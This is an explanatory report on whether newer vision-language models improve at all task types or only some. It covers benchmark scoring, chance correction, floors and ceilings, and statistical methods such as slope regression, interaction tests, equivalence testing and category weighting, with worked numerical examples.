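# Whether newer vision-language models improve at every type of task or only at some

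## Vision-language models, their tasks and their scores

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text together and can relate one to the other. Some VLMs, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, can take a photograph along with a question about it, while others match pictures to a search phrase. Developers release new VLMs every few months, and average scores on standard tests tend to rise with each release. These averages combine many types of task, so they don't show whether newer VLMs improve at all of them or only at some.

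In early 2026, the best vision-language models roughly matched human experts on one test but scored far below people on another. The first, MMMU, is a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, tables and charts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the best model on MMMU in February 2026 scored 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert. The second, ClockBench, tests the ability to tell the time from pictures of analog clocks. The best model in March 2026 scored 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. When models answered incorrectly, their median error was one to three hours, compared with about three minutes for people.

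VLMs can improve quickly at a task while still doing poorly at it. On the same clock leaderboard, GPT-5 High scored 11.1% and its successor, GPT-5.4 High, scored 50.6%. Clock reading was still far below human level, but it was improving quickly in at least that family of models. This report is mostly about how fast VLMs improve at tasks, rather than how good they are at them.

### How the models work

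A generative VLM reads an image and a prompt and writes an answer. The usual design, as Hugging Face's *Vision Language Models (Better, faster, stronger)* (2025) describes for several models, joins an image encoder to a language model. In outline:

1. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
2. It turns each patch into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches, so that the vector for a patch of brown fur can also carry something about the dog around it.
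3. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format of tokens, the word-sized or smaller units that a language model works on. The prompt goes through a similar conversion.
4. The system places the image tokens and the text tokens in one sequence and feeds it to the language model. *AffordanceLLM* (2024), a system for working out how a person could use an object in a picture, follows this scheme.
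5. The language model produces the answer one token at a time. "Reasoning" models first write out a long chain of intermediate steps.

The encoder can be a small part of the model. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists an image encoder of about 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is under 2% of the 31 billion in the model's name. The split between encoder and language model is one reason to expect uneven progress. A stronger language model can apply more medical or engineering knowledge to a question about a diagram, but it cannot recover a detail that the encoder failed to pass on.

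A contrastive VLM scores how well an image and a text match, but does not generate text. The best-known examples are CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP, from Google. One encoder turns the image into a single vector and another does the same for the text. Training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To identify the animal in an image, a user supplies candidate captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Each caption's score is the dot product v · tᵢ, where v is the image vector and tᵢ is the caption's vector, and the model's answer is the caption with the highest score.

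Contrastive and generative models can share parts, but a result for one kind need not hold for the other. Kimi-VL, a generative model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses an image encoder derived from SigLIP, a contrastive model. A contrastive model compresses the whole image into one vector, so details such as the number of chairs or the order of objects on a shelf may be lost. Hugging Face notes that matching systems which keep a separate vector for each patch and each word capture nuances better but require more resources. A generative model passes many image tokens to a language model, which can process them in steps but can also answer from patterns learned in training while largely ignoring the image. The two kinds are also tested differently. A contrastive model can only choose among supplied captions, so a counting question becomes a choice between "three dogs" and "four dogs".

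Results differ even within the matching task. *What Vision-Language Models ‘See’ when they See Scenes* (2021) compared three models on matching images to text about single objects and to text about the whole scene. Only CLIP did consistently well on both. That result is old and covers only matching, so it has no direct bearing on whether a current chatbot can describe a scene.

### The types of task

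A task type, or category, is a group of test items meant to require the same ability. Several examples below come from *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (2026), in which Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues tested 18 VLMs and more than 2,000 people on 15 scene-understanding tasks.

- Recognising objects: list ten things visible in a photograph.
- Describing scenes: describe a photograph well enough that someone else could pick it out from the description alone.
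- Reading documents and charts: find the year, the county and the parcel number on a scanned tax certificate. Charts, screenshots and sheet music belong here too.
- Expert knowledge questions with images: take the constraints from a table and apply them to a word problem, or use a diagram to answer a question in medicine.
- Counting: say how many blocks there are in a picture of a stack.
- Fine visual discrimination: follow one line through a tangle of crossings to its end, or tell the hour hand of a clock from the minute hand.
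- Spatial relations and viewpoint: say whether the mug is behind the box, or on which side it stands for a person sitting across the table. In robotics the questions extend to where to grasp an object, one of the kinds that Bhat (2026), in *BOP-ASK*, covers.
- Social cues: say which of several objects a person in the picture is looking at.
- Affordances, meaning what a scene or object lets a person do in it: name every surface where one might sit down to rest, or tell a blind person how to walk through the scene.

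A model can score very differently on similar types of task. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on identification but 63.5% on counting in a test from *Claude Fable 5 vs Kimi K2.5*, a comparison page by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools.

The borders between task types are a matter of judgement. Reading a clock takes fine discrimination (which hand is longer), a spatial judgement (where it points) and a little arithmetic, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. Test designers also group tasks at very different levels of detail. Rosenberg and colleagues arranged their 15 tasks in five groups, while *BabyVision*, a test of basic visual skills that need little language, divides 388 items into 22 subtypes. With fewer than 18 items per subtype on average, one more correct answer raises a subtype's score by more than five points. A claim that "spatial reasoning" has stalled therefore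 depends on which items, and how many, the designer put in that category.

### What a score measures

The score on most of these tests is accuracy, the percentage of items that a model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't reflect how far off a wrong answer is. On a strict clock-reading test, an answer that is off by one minute counts the same as one that is off by five hours.

Accuracy also depends on the test items. When ClockBench appeared in 2025, the best model scored 13.3%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that GPT-4o had reached 54.8% a year earlier in a different study, on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. The lower score doesn't show that models got worse, because the newer test was harder. Scores can show a change in the models only if the items and the grading are the same.

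The chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 25% for questions with four options and 50% for yes-or-no questions. For an open question it is close to zero: a random guess at the time, to the minute, has one chance in 720. A common correction expresses a score as a share of the distance from chance to perfect:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

By this formula, a model that scores 40% on four-option questions is 15/75, or 20%, of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A model that scores 60% on yes-or-no questions is also 20% of the way, although the uncorrected scores are 20 points apart.

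A human baseline is the score people get on the same items as the models, so it depends on who those people were. The MMMU figure of 88.6% is the best human expert's score. ClockBench's baseline comes from people reading ordinary clocks. The Decoder reported it as 89.1% at launch, while the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page now shows 90.7%. *BabyVision* compares models with six-year-olds and with adults, whose average was 94.1. "Human level" can therefore mean the level of a specialist on one test and of a child on another, which makes it hard to compare ten-point gaps between models and humans across tests.

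Near the top and bottom of the scale, real differences in ability hardly change the score. The BabyVision line-tracing task shows this at the low end, or floor. One model reached 83.3% and most of the others scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. A model that loses the line at the last crossing gets the same zero as one that never finds it. Several generations of models could therefore get better at tracing without scoring above zero until one of them could follow a line to its end.

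The ceiling, or high end of the range, is usually somewhat below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine widely used text benchmarks it examined. If the key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. Scores in a category near its ceiling stop rising even if the models keep improving.

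Some tasks have no answer key. For example, many surfaces in a room might do as a seat, and people will disagree about the best one. For these tasks, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how close a model's description came to human descriptions of the same picture. They used separate language models to turn every description into a vector, took the cosine distance between vectors, and scaled it by how much people differed among themselves. A smaller distance means the model's description is closer in meaning to the human ones.

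An answer can resemble a person's without being correct. *Humans vs. AI*, a conference abstract that also used cosine distances, reported an average distance of 0.22 for general knowledge about scenes and objects and 0.29 for affordances. The AI descriptions were also about twice as long as the human ones, at 28.3 words against 14.4. Part of such a distance may come from style, and a model could name a suitable seat in a way that no person would.

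### Three possible answers

The question has three possible answers. All task types may improve at similar rates, in which case one overall score is a fair guide to each. All may improve but at different rates, in which case an average correctly shows that every type is improving but misstates how quickly many of them are. Or some types may stay the same or even get worse while the average rises.

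Developers' release tables are evidence against similar rates of improvement across types of task. Google DeepMind lists these scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The last column gives the share of the older model's errors that the newer one removed.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 11.4% | 72.7% | 61.3 | 69% |
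| MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) | 68.0% | 81.0% | 13.0 | 41% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (complex charts) | 69.6% | 81.4% | 11.8 | 39% |

The gain on screen tasks was almost five times the gain on MMMU-Pro in percentage points, but less than twice as large in the share of errors removed. The gap is wider in points because scores on screen tasks started at 11%, which left far more room to rise than the 68% starting score on MMMU-Pro.

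For that reason, the same test can show a very different gain one generation later. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The gain was only 15.8 points, but errors again fell by about 68%. Between the same two models, the score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows a large gain on charts in a single step, from 44.8% on the Chartography test for Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2.

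Scores rose in all of these categories, so they don't show whether newer models improve at every task by different amounts or fail to improve at some. Companies also chose these tests for their product announcements, and they have little reason to advertise a skill that did not improve. For affordances, however, Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap between model and human descriptions that did not shrink with newer releases.

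Showing that scores in a category are flat takes more evidence than showing that they have improved. Suppose the scores rise by an estimated two points a year, give or take six. The data then fit a sizable gain and a slow decline about equally well, so we can't tell whether the category is improving. Calling it flat requires an estimate precise enough to rule out any gain large enough to matter in practice.

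## How a trend over release date is estimated

The simplest estimate of a trend is a straight line through a plot of models' scores against their release dates:

score = a + b × date + error

Here a is the line's height at the starting date, and b is its slope, the change in score per year. The error is the distance between a model's score and the line. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit the line, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

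The slope measures how fast scores rose but can't explain why, because developers may change the training data, the size of the model and how long it reasons between releases, and the release date stands in for all of these. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, plotted accuracy against release date for 15 models on questions about 116 occupations, and called the date "a coarse proxy for model generation, not a causal variable". Accuracy rose from 33.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 60.3% for GPT-5.4, and they noted that some of the rise might come from extra training on professional material. ORQA, like EconEvals and EdgeBench, two other sources of examples below, did not test VLMs across task types, so all three illustrate only the method.

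### A worked example

Suppose five models come out six months apart and a tester scores each on two categories, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Months since the first release | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 31 |
| 6 | 48 | 29 |
| 12 | 58 | 33 |
| 18 | 66 | 30 |
| 24 | 74 | 32 |

The slopes take four steps:

1. Convert the dates to years and subtract their average, which is 1. This gives −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.
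2. Square these numbers and add them up: 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5.
3. Multiply each number from step 1 by the score at that date and add up the results. For A this is −40 − 24 + 0 + 33 + 74 = 43. For B it is −31 − 14.5 + 0 + 15 + 32 = 1.5.
4. Divide by 2.5. The slope is 17.2 points a year for A and 0.6 for B.

The uncertainty in the slope depends on how far the scores fall from the line. B's line passes through 30.4, 30.7, 31, 31.3 and 31.6, so the errors are 0.6, −1.7, 2, −1.3 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 9.1. Dividing by 3 (five points minus the two fitted quantities, a and b) gives a variance of 3.03. The standard error of the slope is then √(3.03 / 2.5) = 1.10 points a year. With so few points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, from about −2.9 to 4.1 points a year. The same calculation for A gives 15.9 to 18.5.

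B's interval excludes A's rate of improvement but includes a slow gain, such as four points a year, which would raise B by 20 points in five years.

### Testing whether two slopes differ

A's slope is significantly above zero and B's is not, but that alone doesn't show that the slopes differ. A noisy category can miss significance even if it is improving as fast as the others. The way to find out is to put both categories into one regression and estimate the difference between their slopes:

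score = a + d × B + b × date + c × B × date + error

B is 1 for scores in category B and 0 for scores in category A, so the slope is b for A and b + c for B. Statisticians call the term with c a category × date interaction. If c is zero, the two lines are parallel.

In the example, c is 0.6 − 17.2 = −16.6. Because the same five models took both tests, we can estimate the uncertainty in c from the gap between each model's two scores. The gaps are 9, 19, 25, 36 and 42 points, and they widen by 16.6 points a year. The 95% interval is 13.8 to 19.4, which excludes zero, so the slopes clearly differ. Using gaps also removes any luck or strength that raised both of a model's scores equally.

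*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports a test of this form on a text model, OLMo 7B. The researchers scored versions of the model saved during its training and tested whether accuracy on analogies rose at the same rate when the model had to produce an answer as when it only had to choose one. The interaction between training step and question format was significant (p = 0.008), so the rates differed. The test for VLMs replaces training step with release date and question format with category.

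With more than two categories, the regression gives each its own slope. A likelihood-ratio test then compares its fit with that of a regression that has a single slope for all categories. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a similar comparison, with a term that lets differences between models vary by subject area.

A fuller version works on single answers instead of average scores:

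log-odds of a correct answer = category level + category slope × date + model effect + item effect + model-in-category effect

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The model effect measures how strong a model is for its date, and the item effect measures how easy an item is. The last term accounts for a model being unusually good or bad at one category. All three are random effects, which means the regression treats them as draws from a wider population of models and items and estimates how much they vary.

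Without the model terms, the regression would overstate the evidence. If each category had 300 items, five models would give 1,500 answers per category, but there would still be only five release dates. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends including terms like the model-in-category effect when a condition varies within the units under study, as category varies within each model, unless the software can't fit them.

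The item effect matters because all the models answer the same questions. The research non-profit METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's researchers were more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's estimate.

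A different set of items can still change the slope. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for the old GPT-4 models went down, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went up. The two doubling-time estimates also used slightly different sets of models, but METR thought the new tasks probably differed a little in difficulty from the old ones.

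### Flat or undetermined

Category B has no significant trend, but that alone isn't enough to call it flat. In another category, C, the same five models score 33, 24, 39, 25 and 34. Its slope is also 0.6 points a year, but its 95% interval runs from about −14 to 15. That interval is too wide to tell a gain from a decline, so C is undetermined.

Equivalence testing sets a stricter standard. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest yearly change that would matter in practice, and then runs two tests, one to rule out a gain that large and one to rule out a decline that large. With each test at the 5% level, a category passes if the 90% confidence interval for its yearly change lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

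The 90% interval for B's trend is −2.0 to 3.2 points a year. This fits within a margin of five points either way, so we can call B flat, but it doesn't fit within a margin of three, which would leave B undetermined. Someone who only wants to rule out a gain needs to check only the upper limit, 3.2.

Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, because the conclusion depends on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), on detecting changes in how text models behave, uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. It defines a range of effects too small to matter and reports the probability that the true effect lies in that range.

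Small tests can rarely show that a category is flat. On 100 items, a model whose true score is 31% will typically score about 4.6 points above or below that by chance. (The scatter in a trend is somewhat smaller if every model answers the same items, because the ease of the items then affects all of them.) With five models over two years, this scatter gives a 95% interval of about nine points a year either side of the estimated slope, so the tester could not rule out a gain of five points a year even if the true slope were zero. More items reduce the scatter, but not the part that comes from real differences between models. More models or a longer period also help. Spreading the same five models over four years would halve the standard error of the slope.

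### All models or only the frontier

A trend through all models describes the typical release, while a frontier trend describes the best model available at each date. If developers start to release many small, cheap models, the average release may stop improving even while the best one keeps getting better.

Researchers define the frontier in several ways:

- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used the highest score that any model had reached by each date.
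- In *EdgeBench* (2026), a test of long, open-ended tasks, researchers at ByteDance fitted a line to the top two models at each release date. They measured how much each model improved its results in two hours of work on 18 tasks. On a logarithmic scale the line rose steadily, with a doubling about every three months. They had left out tasks whose main difficulty was visual.
- *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for estimating how long tasks would take people, uses the best model in each two-month window for its forecast.

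Using the record score in a category biases the trend upward, because a record can never fall. In category B, the record at the five dates is 31, 31, 33, 33 and 33. Its slope is 1.2 points a year, twice that of the actual scores, entirely because the record omits the dips. The bias grows with the number of models. Among ten equally able models whose scores vary by about two points through luck, the best will on average score three points above their true level. If more models come out each year, the record will rise gradually even if the models don't improve.

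One remedy is to choose the frontier models by their overall score, or by their score on a separate set of items, and then use all of their scores in the category, including the low ones.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Percentage points are easy to read, but the starting score limits how large a gain can be, as the ScreenSpot-Pro results showed. Log-odds give more weight to gains near either end of the scale. If one category goes from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 95%, the first gains twice as many percentage points, but the second gains more in log-odds (0.75 versus 0.41).

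The choice between points and log-odds matters most when categories start at different levels. Krakauer fitted a separate line to each of several text benchmarks and found slopes from 9 points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because MMLU scores were approaching a ceiling that he put at 94%. A significant interaction in points can shrink or disappear in log-odds, and vice versa. In the five-model example, A improves faster than B on both scales. The odds of a correct answer roughly double each year in A and rise by about 3% a year in B.

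Log-odds are undefined at accuracies of 0% and 100%, and near those values a few items can change them a lot. They also don't account for guessing, so on multiple-choice tests the researcher should correct for the chance level first. It is sensible to report the slopes for both accuracy and log-odds, and to be wary of a conclusion that holds for only one.

Even on a well-chosen scale, equal steps may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They found that the AI systems had almost equal difficulty with all tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold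 increases.

The straight line is also an assumption. Krakauer compared it with S-shaped curves for the best scores on five tests. An S-shaped curve fitted best on three tests, and a straight line fitted best on the other two. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable curve shapes fit METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. It is therefore safest to use a slope to summarize the period the data cover.

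### One ability score from many tests

Individual tests come and go, so older and newer models have often taken different ones. A latent ability score gets around this by estimating a single underlying ability for each model from whatever tests it took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

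The fit adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and α values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no test in common can be compared through other models that share tests with both. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they anchored it to one test, WinoGrande. The fit does not use release dates. When they plotted the abilities against the dates afterwards, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

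The S-shaped curve allows for the floor and ceiling of each test, which a straight line through raw scores does not. A single ability estimate can't show whether models are failing to improve in some categories, because the fit uses one number to account for a model's scores in all of them. Any difference between categories becomes part of the fit's error. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than their overall ability predicted and several Claude models did worse. The result also depends on the choice of tests, because splitting one test into two doubles its weight.

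There is direct evidence that a single score misses much of how VLMs differ. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) analysed the scores of 265 VLMs on 14 tests, with the models split into three groups by release period. In each group, it took eight or nine separate dimensions to account for 95% of the variation between models. Some of those dimensions may be noise, but if the scores depended on only one ability, one dimension would have accounted for all the variation.

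To compare task categories, a researcher can estimate each model's ability separately in each category and then regress those abilities on release date. Each category's ability scale has arbitrary units unless the researcher anchors it, so a gain of half a unit a year in counting may not equal the same gain in chart reading. Converting the slopes into expected scores on a fixed set of items makes them comparable, but it also reintroduces the scores' floor and ceiling.

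### Standard errors and related models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) regressed scores on release date for eight text models from May 2024 to November 2025. The models worked on simulated purchasing, scheduling and pricing, with 12 versions of each task at the hardest level. Scores rose by 41 points a year in purchasing, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing.

Each of these regressions had 96 scores from only eight models. A model's 12 scores tend to fall on the same side of the regression line, because a model that is strong for its date is strong on most versions of the task. Fish and colleagues therefore clustered the standard errors by model, which allows the errors in one model's scores to be correlated. Treating all 96 scores as independent would usually make the confidence intervals too narrow.

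Clustering works best with many more than eight clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites two well-known remedies: a bias correction by Bell and McCaffrey, and a bootstrap by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, which repeatedly simulates new data to see how much the estimate varies. A simpler option is to average each model's scores into one number, as in the worked example, and accept the wider interval that comes with a small sample.

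Models from the same developer are not independent data points, because they often share training data and parts of their design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors also become more alike as models become more capable. The newest models in a sample may therefore add less independent evidence than the oldest.

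If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, their effective sample size is about k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), meaning they carry about as much information as that many independent models. For nine models with a correlation of 0.44, that is about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports about the same number for nine text models from seven families that judged the same items. This figure doesn't apply directly to a trend, which uses differences between models as well as what they share, but it shows that the number of models can be a poor measure of the amount of evidence.

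Related models can also bias the slope. If one developer releases six variants in the same month and all of them count poorly, they lower the end of the counting trend line as much as six models from separate teams would. Keeping one variant per release or giving each model family the same total weight prevents this.

Clustering by family instead of by model gives more accurate intervals, but it needs many families. The eight models in EconEvals come from only three developers. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats families as the units, and in its simulations the intervals were reliable with 100 or more families. Few studies of VLMs could gather that many. One check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the ranking of the category slopes changes.

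### What can distort a slope

If small models make up a larger share of the sample in later years, the estimated slope will be too low, because small models usually score lower than large ones. Suppose that models of every size gain 10 points a year and that small ones score 15 points below large ones. If the share of small models rises steadily from none to half over two years, the measured slope will be only 6.25 points a year. The bias is larger in categories where size affects scores more, so categories can appear to improve at different rates when they don't. Comparing only models of similar size, or adding a term for size or price to the regression, can correct for this. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) plots accuracy against release date for 75 VLMs and leaves out smaller versions of a model when the full-size one is included.

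If newer models get more time to reason than older ones did, the slope will be too high because it includes the effect of the extra time, especially in categories where long reasoning helps. A strict limit on output can have the opposite effect by cutting off models that would have reached the answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that the limit affects comparisons between generations. Later models tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens on every test, but whether they also gained more from extra tokens beyond that point varied from test to test. A good study therefore sets the same limit for all models or fits a separate trend at each of several limits.

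Small differences in the prompt mostly add noise to the estimated trend. In *Dating the Model* (2026), changing only the date in the instructions given to nine text models changed their accuracy, but no date was consistently better across models or datasets. Such noise widens the interval around the slope without biasing it, and averaging over several prompts reduces it. A change in the testing setup that coincides with release date is more serious because it can bias the slope. When METR switched to new testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks. If METR had kept the old results for older models and used the new software only for newer ones, part of the trend would have come from the software. Rerunning all the models with one setup removes the problem, as long as the older ones are still available.

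**Leaked test items.** Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. Those models can then score well from memory, which makes the slope too high, especially in categories with older tests. Krishnan and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's accuracy on questions from sources published before and after its training data ended. Memorisation would make models less accurate on the newer sources, but 14 of the 15 models were at least as accurate on them. However, only three questions came from after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the newer questions may have been easier.

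*OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, checks for leaked tasks in a way that allows for differences in difficulty. It has 46 tasks from October 2025 and 38 from April 2026. It compared the two sets to see whether the gain from an older model to a newer one was larger on the October tasks, which had been public for longer. The difference was +0.7 points for Claude, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The interval was wide and included zero, so the paper found no clear sign of a leak but could not exclude one. The surest protection against leaks is to write new items after the last model's training has ended and give them to every model.

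Test designers often discard questions that current models can already answer. This keeps a test hard, but it lowers the scores of the models used for filtering and makes the estimated slope too steep. Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the newer one correctly answers 15 of the 40 that the older one missed. If the designer keeps only those 40, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 37.5%, although they did equally well on the full set.

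Real filters are usually milder. In ORQA, the designers removed questions that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could all answer. That was enough to distort those models' results. The correlation between the correct answers of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.07, whereas such correlations were above 0.9 for the strongest models. A filter built on one model also doesn't work for the next. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions, filtered until one model could no longer find the answers from the options alone. GPT-5.6 could still find about half of them that way.

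Leaving the filtering models out of the regression removes most of this bias. Their close relatives may also need to be left out, because *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter. Choosing the items without looking at any model's answers is better still.

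A test with 22 subtypes, like BabyVision, gives 22 chances to find a difference in trend by luck. If all 22 had the same true slope and a researcher compared each with the overall trend at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 68%, assuming the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest of the 22 p-values with 0.05/22, the next with 0.05/21 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

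Neither correction removes the bias in the estimate itself. The category with the lowest slope out of 22 is probably lowest partly by chance, so its true slope is likely to be somewhat higher. Random effects for the category slopes reduce this bias by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly for categories with the least data. The researcher can also retest that category on new items, where the same chance error should not recur.

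## Why an average can rise while a category stands still

An overall score is usually a weighted average of category scores:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the score in the first category, w₁ is its weight, and so on for all k categories. The weights add up to 1. If every model takes every category and the weights stay the same, the slopes combine in the same way:

overall slope = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ

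where b₁ is the slope of the first category. This works because least squares multiplies each score by a number that depends only on the release dates, so we can average the scores first or the slopes afterwards. In the five-model example above, category A gained 17.2 points a year and B gained 0.6, so their equally weighted average gained 8.9.

Suppose that four categories gain 10 points a year and a fifth gains nothing. With equal weights, the average gains 8 points a year. If the flat category holds 5% of the items and every item counts equally, the average gains 9.5. Someone who sees only the average can't tell whether all five categories improved or only four. Even if that fifth category lost 10 points a year, the average would still gain 9.

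Task sizes in real tests can be this uneven. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) uses 23,146 examples in 13 tasks. Passage extraction (quoting the part of a page that answers a query) has 500 examples, and entity extraction (listing the names, places, dates and so on in a document) has 2,968. The overall score gives each task the same weight, 7.7%. If each example counted equally, passage extraction would count for 2.2% of the score and entity extraction for 12.8%.

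Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 57.6 on this test, and Gemma 4 31B, released about a year later, averaged 65.4. The largest gain was in converting a page to Markdown, a simple formatting language, where the score rose from 44.7 to 70.3. That task contributed 2 points of the 7.8-point rise in the average. The score for passage extraction fell from 46.7 to 43.6, but this lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

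Testers can also change the weights unintentionally by including several tests of the same skill. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and physical reasoning. Two tests that asked models to point to a place in an image produced almost identical rankings, as did two tests of spatial relations. When the researchers merged each pair into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports a similar effect in text-only tests. Trimming overrepresented subject areas substantially changed overall accuracy on tests where models did much better in some areas than in others.

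### When the mix changes

The average can rise even though no category has improved if the categories are weighted differently for each model. For example, an older and a newer model could be equally good at chart questions and at another task, with both scoring higher on charts. The newer model would still get a higher average if its test had a larger share of chart questions.

| | Share of older model's test | Older model's score | Share of newer model's test | Newer model's score |
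|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reading | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Counting | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | | 55% | | 70% |

If the newer model had been two points worse at both tasks, its average would still have been 68%, 13 points above the older model's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. It comes from comparing averages of averages, as *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains, and isn't a logical contradiction.

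A growing share of large models can also raise the average even if models of each size are no better than before, just as a growing share of small models makes a slope too low.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) used simulations to show that simple averages can rank systems wrongly when each system has taken a different set of items and some sets are harder than others. Published scores are prone to this problem because developers choose which tests to report. Navasardyan and Davtyan had to run 159 missing evaluations themselves to complete their table of scores.

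The remedy is to give every model the same items or to reweight the scores to a common mix. Gabburo and colleagues used reweighting to compare languages. Models averaged 55.7 on English documents and 50.6 on German ones, but the subject matter differed between languages. Law, for instance, made up 4.9% of the English examples and 35.9% of the Italian ones. Reweighting every language to the same mix of subjects left the gap between the best and worst languages almost unchanged, so the mix was not the cause of the gap.

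### The general factor

Many studies test a large number of models without fitting a trend over release date. They can still show whether models that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, usually by calculating the correlation between scores on every pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tasks lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

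In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. Researchers have since found the same pattern in AI models. The general factor is their name for the single dimension that best summarises how scores on many tasks rise and fall together.

One common way to find it is principal component analysis. The researcher first rescales each task's scores to have the same variance. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of tasks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If all K tasks correlate equally with one another at r, it accounts for this share of the total variance:

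share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The average correlation between Navasardyan and Davtyan's 12 tests was 0.487. With those values, the formula gives the first component 53% of the variance, close to the 55.2% they found. In studies of people, according to Krakauer, the share is typically 40–60%.

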